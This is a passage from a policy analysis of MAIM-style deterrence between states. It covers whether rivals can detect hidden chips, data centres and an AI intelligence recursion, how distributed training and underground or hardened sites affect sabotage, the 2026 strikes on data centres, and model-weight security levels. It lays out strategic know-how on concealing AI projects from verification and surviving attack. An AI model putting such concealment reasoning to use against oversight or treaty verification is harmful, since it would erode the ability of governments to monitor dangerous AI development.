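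The most detailed estimate of how many chips might escape detection comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose Plan A imagines an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a companion estimate, made with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The comment puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The group says that its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

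Those figures assume an agreement that the United States enforces competently. Under MAIM in its minimal form, neither side has auditors in the other's chip factories or access to its customer records, so more compute could go undetected. But a state threatening sabotage may act on suspicion rather than the unambiguous proof that a treaty might require, though doing so raises the risk of false alarms.

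A site is easiest to find during construction. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and little changes on the outside afterwards. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) similarly concludes that satellites, combined with supply-chain checks, would probably track the construction of a data centre at sea well but would have much more trouble finding it once complete, unless its maintenance revealed it.

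In an open country, paperwork also helps reveal projects. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by the data firm Cleanview, describes how it found more than 500 planned American sites, although developers often work through obscure holding companies for as long as they can. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that even there, Epoch AI expects to miss some obscure sites, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

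Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could deliberately hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A cluster of 100,000 would have about half the compute of Google Omaha. Whether such a cluster is dangerous depends on how much compute an intelligence recursion needs, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount required for any given capability. For now, a state that needs the largest clusters will struggle to hide them, but it would have a better chance if it could manage with a tenth of the compute.

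### The use of a known site

Google Omaha is also an example of a site that observers can see without knowing for certain who uses it. Epoch AI estimates its power at 237 MW and names four types of Google chip it probably contains, but lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Epoch AI acknowledges on its website, in a passage that 404 Media quotes, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre might not reveal who uses it and how much.

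The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of AI systems that do research, and all of these jobs draw power and give off heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* casts doubt on whether satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from others, let alone one AI workload from another. The Federation of American Scientists finds that vehicles may be the only visible sign of activity at a finished site. Arnold gives an example in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service.

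This is awkward for a red line at the intelligence recursion. Building a data centre takes many months and every stage is visible, but a company could start a recursion by changing the software on chips it already owns. By watching construction, a rival can learn long in advance that a recursion will become possible, but not when it begins.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors with physical access to the chips, aided by cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, could verify what a declared site is doing and, as a last resort, have it switched off. They therefore rank undeclared sites as the hardest part of enforcing a treaty. A rival looking from outside has nearly the opposite problem, because it can find the big sites but cannot see what they are doing.

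A rival would learn more about a hidden project from its people than from its buildings. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on an online forum, considers whether a company could automate its research in secret. Employees might leak the news or blow the whistle, and the risk grows with the number who know and the importance of what they know. Foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, would probably find out anyway. The company might also need customers to use its newest models to improve them. These are good reasons to doubt that a large laboratory could keep such a secret for years. They would be somewhat weaker during a recursion, when AI systems do the work and fewer people need to know the details.

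### Arnold's four problems

Jason Ross Arnold raises four objections to MAIM in an AI Frontiers article about the difficulty of observing AI progress. The first is that MAIM's supporters rely on poor proxies for AI progress. They emphasise chips, computing power and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model architectures and efficient use of data, none of which an observer can photograph.

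Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, partly because of better algorithms, according to its developers. The release shocked financial markets. According to The Cipher Brief, a security publication that Arnold quotes, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, which suggested that American intelligence had not warned them about DeepSeek's progress.

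Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in February 2026 of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Copying brings a developer close to the frontier but does not obviously carry it past, so R1 is weaker evidence that a rival could take the lead unseen. Anyone who judged DeepSeek by its chips would still have underestimated it. Outsiders also learned what R1 could do only because DeepSeek published the model, which a government trying to hide a breakthrough would not do.

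Arnold's second problem is that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before its rivals clearly understood what had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, on most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. But rivals would have that long only if they noticed the start. If they took six months to recognise a one-year recursion, they would have six months left to become certain, choose a response and carry it out.

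The third problem is that many organisations are working towards superintelligence at once. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, many with several sites and decentralised ways of working, plus European companies such as Mistral. Probably only a few of these organisations have enough compute for a recursion, so there are fewer serious suspects than laboratories. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI-assisted verification could help once development needs less centralisation. Arnold objects that those tools do not exist yet and might arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

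Finally, spying can escalate the conflict. An agent who can tell how advanced a rival's model is can probably also learn how the rival made it, and the rival can't know which the agent came for. Each side would respond with more secrecy and counterespionage. The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly tolerated some spying during the Cold War because it helped keep the nuclear balance stable, but Arnold notes that botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalations. Arnold considers it an open question whether the two sides would accept espionage in AI for the sake of stability.

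The sympathetic reader who commented on the Wildeford and Delaney article viewed theft more favourably, as arguably a maiming attack in itself, because it narrows the gap between the two states' AI. That is a fair point about the balance of power, but it gives the victim no reason to leave its project exposed.

Arnold also argues that a threatened state has good reason to mislead its rivals. China, for example, might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced than it is, because rivals have no reason to sabotage a project that seems far behind. If the United States detected the deception, it would trust China's later reassurances less, including true ones.

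Companies usually have an incentive to seem more advanced than they are. The Ajman developer exaggerated its progress, and firms that need investors and customers have reasons to do the same. A government that wanted its laboratories to seem behind would have to restrain their publicity and perhaps hold back products that earn money. But a laboratory could still sell a good model while saying nothing about a better one, or about how much of its research is now done by AI.

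### The capability of the models

Leading laboratories have models stronger than any they have released, so a rival can infer only a laboratory's minimum capabilities from its released models. Wildeford and Delaney warned in 2025 that a rival might be unable to judge an AI's offensive capabilities even if the work were done openly. Events at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, have since been a good test of how much an outsider can learn about a laboratory's progress, under far better conditions than a spy could expect.

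METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models.

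METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate drew on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

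METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up rival developers. That motive is both commercial and safety-related, since a company worried about the pace of AI would not want to help its competitors go faster. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic was responding to a threat of sabotage.

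The redactions are therefore not evidence that such threats cause secrecy. They matter because ordinary business confidentiality already covers the information a rival would most want. A government could hide its laboratories' progress by letting them keep their usual secrets and asking them to publish a little less, without burying anything or building a decoy.

Anthropic had also been more definite in public than in private. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, it stated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),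 METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference in wording between the two versions of the report was small and may not have been meant to mislead, but it concerned the quantity that a rival watching for a recursion would try to measure.

A rival could still learn something, because METR was free to publish its main conclusions and commentators drew bold inferences from them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, much the same thing as an intelligence recursion, perhaps less than a year away. A foreign intelligence service could also read the redacted material if it had a spy with access to the company's files.

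But reading the files would not settle how much research has sped up. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. If invited experts with eleven weeks and the staff's cooperation cannot tell whether research has sped up by a third or threefold, foreign analysts working from stolen fragments will struggle to do better. Eleven weeks would also be a large part of a recursion that lasts only months.

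The main difficulty with using autonomous AI research as a red line is that a rival may not see a project cross it. The line depends on how work is divided between people and software inside a laboratory, which can change without a new building, chip shipment or product. Hendrycks has predicted that rivals could discern a recursion, and full autonomy may be easier to recognise than the partial automation METR was measuring. Anyone inside would notice thousands of AI systems doing research without direction from staff, but a rival would need a person inside, or at least access to the computer systems, at the right time.

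Hiding capability is also cheap, which affects the incentives set out earlier. In the worked example, an open project is worth 10, while one at a hidden site is worth 25 after the state spends 15 on concealment. Suppose instead that the state leaves its site in plain view and spends only 2 on secrecy about its models. If its rival then has a 60% chance of recognising the danger in time, and sabotage works 80% of the time when tried, the project fails 48% of the time and is worth 40. These numbers are invented, and a nervous rival might attack a visible site even without recognising the danger, but they illustrate why a state might choose to keep quiet about its models before it pays to conceal a building.

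### How far lax security and large sites help

MAIM's defenders reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, and that most laboratories are easy to spy on.

Data centres are hard to hide because of their size, at least while the most dangerous work needs hundreds of thousands of chips. The studies of satellite images and chip sales support this. Their size doesn't show a rival what happens inside or how good the models are, and sites will be easier to hide if smaller clusters become sufficient.

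Lax security makes it hard for a project to hide from a rival how it uses its AI and what that AI can do. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation that favours stronger protection, finds that security at frontier laboratories falls far short of what an attack by a hostile state would require, and describes insiders as a big problem. China may therefore know a good deal about American models that the public does not, and Anthropic's redactions would not prevent this.

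However, this advantage is uneven. Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. Many of these firms release open models, so anyone can study the finished product, but a firm can stop whenever it or its government chooses. The United States might then be able to photograph China's data centres without ever having seen its best models, while China keeps a clearer view of American progress.

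It is also likely to be temporary. A laboratory that learns it is a target for sabotage has good reason to restrict access to its files and vet its staff, and these measures would also protect it from thieves. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such defences to slow a developer down. That is plausible if the laboratory tries to keep a determined state out altogether, but it is much easier to let only a few employees know how much of the research is done by AI.

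Hendrycks and Khoja say poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, but that does not make the threat of sabotage more reliable, because the threat still depends on a state seeing a rival's recursion in time.

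## Spreading a project over many sites

A state that cannot hide its data centres can still divide the work among many of them, so that a rival has to disable several to stop the project. How much this helps depends on whether the surviving sites can continue without the others.

### Why training has stayed in one place

Developers have usually trained frontier models at a single site because the chips must keep exchanging results. Typically, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes part of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts the text better. The groups average their gradients, make the same adjustment to every copy and start on the next batch. The chips update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, and one slow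 group can hold up the rest.

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow to train a large model across many sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over typical home connections. Each exchange of data between sites would take about eight days, and training needs roughly 235,000 exchanges, so the run would take about 5,000 years.

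One solution is to build much faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 American sites, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The sites would process a batch in about five seconds and exchange gradients in under a quarter of a second. A 100-day run would take at most five days longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to construction costs. Nvidia has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

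A project built this way would be easy to stop even though it covered half a continent, because every site takes part in every update and losing one halts the run until engineers reconfigure it. Epoch AI also counts the links between sites as points of failure.

### Training with less communication

The other solution is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of a shared model for many steps before contacting the others. The groups then average the differences between the parameters they all started from and those each has reached, and a second optimisation step uses that average to update the shared model. Each group starts the next round from the updated model. With 500 steps between exchanges, the groups need about 500 times less bandwidth.

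The copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them works less well than keeping them identical. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. A naive extrapolation gives a factor of about 1.8 for 20 groups and about 6 for 10,000.

Results from 2026 are mixed, but some are better than earlier ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that training split across eight groups matched standard training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. The accompanying announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives average benchmark scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for the standard one. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) still treats poorer averaging as a drawback of the method, though it acknowledges that DiLoCo can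 match standard training on a fixed compute budget. In September, *AutoLoCo* (2026) reported a remaining gap in validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Standard training reached 2.72, DiLoCo 2.80 and an improved version 2.78. For a handful of sites, the penalty therefore seems to lie between almost nothing and a third of the compute, but nobody has published a test at frontier scale.

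Even the largest training runs over the internet have been small. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest so far. An average of 17 participants contributed at any one time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They compared the resulting model with earlier ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

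| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Where trained | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet, up to 14 nodes | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet, up to 20 participants at once | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Conventional data centre | 65.6% |

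Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, although it did worse on several tests and the two had different training data. Its participants communicated for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1. Slow connections are therefore no longer the main obstacle to training across many sites. The run used about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025.

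Epoch AI doubts that such networks will catch up with the frontier this decade, because volunteers and small firms will struggle to assemble enough chips. That limit would not apply to a government or large company that already owned enough chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from large cloud companies that link several of their own clusters, as Google has done in its experiments. Douillard reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can roughly provide. A state threatened with sabotage would be more likely to adopt Google's approach than Covenant's.

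### Work that spreads more easily

Much of the work in an advanced AI project is easier to split between sites than pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Different sites can generate the attempts separately, and can use a version of the model that is a few updates old instead of waiting for the latest one. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes in this way, and the nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training. The training nodes still produced the updates, so losing them would stop the model from improving.

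AI systems that do research should be even easier to spread over many sites. Each copy of a finished model needs only enough chips to run it, and the copies can exchange text and code, which take far less bandwidth than gradients. Their largest training experiments would still need many chips working closely together, but much research consists of reading, programming and small tests that fit within one site.

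This matters for MAIM because its main red line is an intelligence recursion, which consists largely of such fleets of AI researchers. If sabotage disabled 80% of the sites running one, about a fifth of the AI researchers would still be at work. The recursion would slow greatly, but it would not stop unless it depended on something at a lost site. Spreading out would also weaken the developing state's security, because every site would need a copy of the model, and each copy would give a spy another chance to steal it.

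### The value of spare capacity

Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of disabling each site, independently of the others. A project with one site has a 20% chance of surviving. If a project has 20 sites, four survive on average, and the project's chance of surviving depends on how many sites it needs.

| Sites needed, out of 20 | Chance that enough survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 5 | 37% |
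| 10 | 0.3% |
| 20 | Practically zero |

A dispersed project that needs half its sites is far more fragile than one housed in a single building. Adding sites does not fix this. With 100 sites, a project that needs 25 of them survives only 13% of the time, because the number of sites left is usually close to the average, which is below 25. A project that needs 15 survives 92% of the time.

Google's newer method lowers the number of sites a project technically needs. In earlier versions of DiLoCo, all the groups of chips had to wait for each other. In the decoupled version, a central synchroniser combines updates from whichever groups are available and can proceed with only one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated frequent breakdowns among 1.2 million chips and found that a system with eight groups spent 88% of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58% for standard training, even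 when the latter could drop failed chips and continue. However, the simulated faults were random and the equipment soon came back, whereas an attacker would choose the targets and try to keep them out of action.

A run that can continue on five of its 20 sites will do so at about a quarter of its former speed. To finish on time, the project would have to start with four times the compute it needs. In the earlier example, an open project cost 10 and was worth 100 if it succeeded. If quadrupling the hardware raised the cost to 40, a 37% chance of success would leave an expected loss of 3, whereas the single site offered an expected gain of 10. Dispersal makes more sense for a company that already uses the other 15 sites to serve customers and could switch them to the project in an emergency, because the spare capacity then costs little until the company needs it.

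Real sites also tend to fail together, because they may run the same software, use the same model of chip or draw power from the same grid. All 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical network are near gas plants in the eastern half of the United States, so a serious gas shortage could affect many at once. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a common weakness that disables every site, and otherwise has to attack them one by one as before. The project that needs five of 20 sites then survives about 19% of the time instead of 37%, and adding sites cannot raise its chances above 50%.

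Distributed training itself creates some of these common weaknesses. Sites that regularly merge their work can pass corrupted results to one another. Covenant-72B accepted contributions from strangers, so Lidin and colleagues had a validator test each contribution and limited how much any single participant could change the model. A state that feared covert sabotage would need similar checks between its own sites. The decoupled version of DiLoCo protects groups from each other's hardware failures, but every group still relies on the synchroniser. Dispersal therefore protects better against missiles, which have to hit each site separately, than against the cyberattacks on the lower rungs of MAIM's ladder.

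### Hundreds of targets or a handful

Mazarr argues that AI projects are already too dispersed for physical attacks to be practical, because neither the United States nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr concludes that the basic threat behind MAIM is not credible. The essay repeats the point about targets from the RAND commentary that Mazarr wrote with Rehman and Mueller, but it does not list the targets, compare them with either side's missiles, or settle whether an attacker would need to hit so many.

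For the largest training runs, it probably would not. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three sites in November 2026 with more than 800 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment: the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic (1,037 MW), xAI's Colossus 2 (946 MW), and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene (824 MW). Epoch AI expects each estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The five largest planned sites should together reach about 9,100 MW by 2028, almost as much power as the hypothetical run over 23 sites.

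Delaney similarly notes that compute is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. A state that lost its few largest sites would lose its best means of training a new frontier model.

A project spread over many sites would still have most of its chips after losing one. At the end of 2025, a leading site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents held less than 2% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. According to the notes to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, most of the world's capacity is outside the sites Epoch tracks, although few of the missing sites are likely to be larger than those it has found. Smaller sites are also harder to detect. Mazarr's figure therefore fits a fleet of AI researchers, which could run almost anywhere, much better than a huge pretraining run. If low-communication training works at frontier scale, the figure will fit pretraining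 better too.

Nuclear weapons are an exception, as Mazarr allows. Delaney considers a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage power grids and electronics across much of the United States and set AI development back by years. Spreading data centres around the country would offer little protection against such a pulse. But this threat is much harder to believe, because China would have to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear power to carry it out.

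### Chip supply

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild destroyed data centres and move training elsewhere. This requires more chips, which come from a supply chain that is much harder to disperse than the data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block that supply chain for months or years.

In the 20-site example, suppose that the rival attacks twice, with the same odds each time, and that the project needs five sites. If the state can restore all 20 between attacks, the project has about a 14% chance of surviving both. If it can't replace any, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Dispersal thus gives the state time to rebuild, but a blocked supply chain limits how much it can rebuild in that time.

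The supply chain is a less useful target against a project that is nearly finished. A blockade does not disable chips a state has already installed, and a recursion lasting only months might finish before the shortage mattered. A blockade would also hurt companies and countries with no part in the project, and the attacker itself if it bought from the same factories. The threat works best while a state is still accumulating hardware, and MIRI's proposed red line at chip production would take advantage of this.

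### Dispersal for other reasons

AI companies have good reasons to spread a project over many sites even if nobody threatens them. Epoch AI reports that American requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, and that utilities prefer several smaller customers to a single huge one that might go bankrupt. It also cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply 76 GW to new data centres if they agreed to cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. Microsoft plans to link large data centres in different regions for training. Douillard presents Google's work as a way to cope with hardware failures, use idle chips and combine old equipment with new, and does not mention sabotage.

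Without the threat of attack, companies would still keep much of their compute together, because training is simpler on a single campus. Epoch AI expects developers to choose the largest sites they can power and to divide their clusters mainly when they want more than 10 GW. If a company had ample power in one place but still split its work into many small sites, that would be better evidence that fear of attack was driving dispersal. No published case fits that description. The largest sites have grown several times over since Superintelligence Strategy appeared in March 2025.

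This is weak evidence against the objection. No government has openly made the threat that MAIM describes, so companies have had little reason to pay for protection from it. Delaney advises those who would rather see the United States race than submit to MAIM to invest in distributed training before such a threat is made. Cloud companies are already making that investment for commercial reasons, which would make dispersal a cheaper response to a future threat.

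## Protecting data centres against attack

A state that cannot hide or scatter its AI project can still harden it, so that its sites survive an attack or resume work soon afterwards. Physical hardening protects buildings, chips, power and cooling from drones and missiles, while digital hardening protects software and models from hackers and disloyal staff. A state would need both, because a bunker would not stop an employee from corrupting a training run.

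### Building underground

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not feasibly protect a bid for dominance from attack. Nobody can currently defend a data centre on the surface against hypersonic missiles, so the state would have to build deep underground. They estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Engineers would have to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground, and could hardly expand the site if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could also sabotage the construction, recruit insiders or hack the finished site. The paper gives no source for its estimates of time and cost.

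The underground project would cost several hundred billion dollars, about as much as Amazon invests in a year or two. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, puts the company's capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion, most of it for new infrastructure. A great power that thought its survival was at stake could probably find the money.

The estimate may also be too high for a project of today's size. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, the first phase of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi will cost $30 billion for one gigawatt (GW) of capacity. If chips and other computing equipment make up two-thirds of that, and building underground triples the cost of everything else, an underground gigawatt would cost $50 billion. A project would then need 6 GW to reach $300 billion.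 The state would still get 40% less computing power for its money than a rival that built on the surface.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Since an ordinary data centre takes 18 to 30 months to build, the paper's estimate implies that an underground one would take 4.5 to 12.5 years. If computing capacity at the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold in three years. At that rate, a bunker designed for today's largest cluster would be far too small by the time it opened. Planners could excavate extra space, but they would have to guess how much power and cooling future chips would need.

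Using existing tunnels would save some of that time. The Reuters report mentions data centres in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe. These sites show that computers can run underground, but the largest known AI clusters are all on the surface.

Heat limits how well burial can protect a data centre. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a 1 GW bunker has to release about 1 GW of heat outside. Iran could put its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain partly because centrifuges give off far less heat. The Lowy Institute notes that data centres depend on exposed cooling units, generators and turbines. An attacker who could not reach the chips might still stop the work by damaging this equipment. The owner would keep the chips and could resume after repairs, though Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some large transformers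 take years to replace.

### The attacks of 2026

States have attacked data centres in two wars. On 1 March 2026, Iran hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone that came down near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from fighting the fires. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS warned customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that further strikes followed until early April and that a chip shortage could slow the repairs.

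Six months later, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE availability zones (groups of data centres that can operate separately). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline too. AWS was still replacing equipment and gave no date for restoring full service. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

Ukraine struck three of the Russian internet company Yandex's six data centres between 8 and 11 October. The strikes halted two and knocked out parts of the third, and Ukraine called them a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). The maker of the drones put the design capacity of the partly damaged site, in Kaluga, at 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities*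 (2026). That would make the site, Yandex's largest, about a sixteenth the size of the largest American AI sites.

Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026) reported that Yandex's search, maps and email began to return within days. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* judged that a full recovery was likely to take months. By 10 November, Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of the data in its customer cloud. It could not recover the rest because the attacks had badly damaged the equipment and the affected customers had no backups on the platform.

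The damage to Russian AI may last longer. The struck sites house Yandex's three supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Days later, Ukraine hit a data centre that the Russian bank Sberbank was still building, an example of the danger during construction that Hendrycks and colleagues described. On 19 October, a Russian ballistic missile attack destroyed a data centre belonging to the Ukrainian telecommunications company Datagroup, which said it could not restore operations there (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026).

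None of these attacks was meant to stop a frontier AI project, and all took place during open wars, so they are weak evidence about whether China or the United States would strike the other's data centres in peacetime. They are much better evidence that data centres are vulnerable, since drones were enough to shut down large commercial ones. Customers' services often came back quickly because other sites could take over, but the wrecked sites took months to repair, if their owners could repair them at all. A training run that needs most of the chips at one site would have to wait for those repairs.

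### How owners and governments responded

The UAE has considered the most ambitious changes. It had planned to build its 5 GW AI campus, a partnership with American technology companies, on a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. Sources told Reuters that it would now probably build a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground. Officials were also considering putting facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The new designs include drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming, and would probably add blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling systems. The first phase would stay where it was, with some extra protection.

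These accounts come from people who spoke anonymously, and Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to completion or what it would cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details for security. If the UAE goes ahead, this will be the first known case of owners dispersing a large AI project mainly because they feared attack. In April, Iran published a video that threatened the site and showed its location on a map, but it had not carried out the threat by June.

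After attacks and an explicit threat, the UAE kept the project and looked for ways to protect it, much as MAIM's critics predict. However, Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli airstrikes and did not offer to spare the campus if the UAE gave up some dangerous kind of AI research. Under MAIM, a country could avoid attack by holding back from such research. The danger may also have discouraged some investment. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI still had not signed a lease for its expected fifth of the campus, though other problems could explain the delay.

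Yandex took the much cheaper measure of changing its cloud's default backup settings, according to *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026). This protects data but not hardware.

Even the UAE's measures would probably not stop a great power's best missiles. But if they stopped small drones and hired arsonists, an attacker would lose methods for which it might deny responsibility. It would have only heavier weapons left, and its threats to use them would be less credible. Protection against cheap weapons also takes far less time than digging a bunker, since the UAE expected to add it to a site already under construction.

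### Security levels for model weights

Cyber sabotage is lower on MAIM's escalation ladder than missile strikes, so digital defences may matter sooner than reinforced buildings. The usual scale for digital defences comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It has five security levels, defined by the kind of attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

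| Security level | Attackers that it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

Levels 4 and 5 differ in how much effort the attacker makes. A state that watches many foreign companies might give up on one with level 4 security. The same state would put far more people and money into attacking a project that it thought threatened its survival. MAIM assumes that states have this fear, so only level 5 would offer much assurance against the sabotage it describes. But level 5 is a standard for preventing theft, so a developer that met it might still have weaknesses that a saboteur could use.

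Laboratories publish too little about their defences for outsiders to place them exactly on this scale. Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most laboratories "remarkably lax" in 2025. Anthropic introduced stricter protections that year, described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It designed them to stop most attackers, but not states that single out the company, which places them closest to level 3 on this scale.

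In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and it had nothing to do with MAIM. The delay gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that protecting a project slows a developer down. Six weeks is short compared with the years needed for a bunker, but it would not be enough to reach level 5 from where most laboratories seem to be.

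### What saved copies protect

Developers save a copy of a training run at regular intervals, because a run can last months and chips often fail. Each copy, called a checkpoint, contains the model's weights, the state of the procedure that adjusts them and the run's place in its training data. After a failure, engineers load the latest checkpoint and continue. If they save every hour, they lose at most an hour of training in a crash, plus the time it takes to get the hardware working again.

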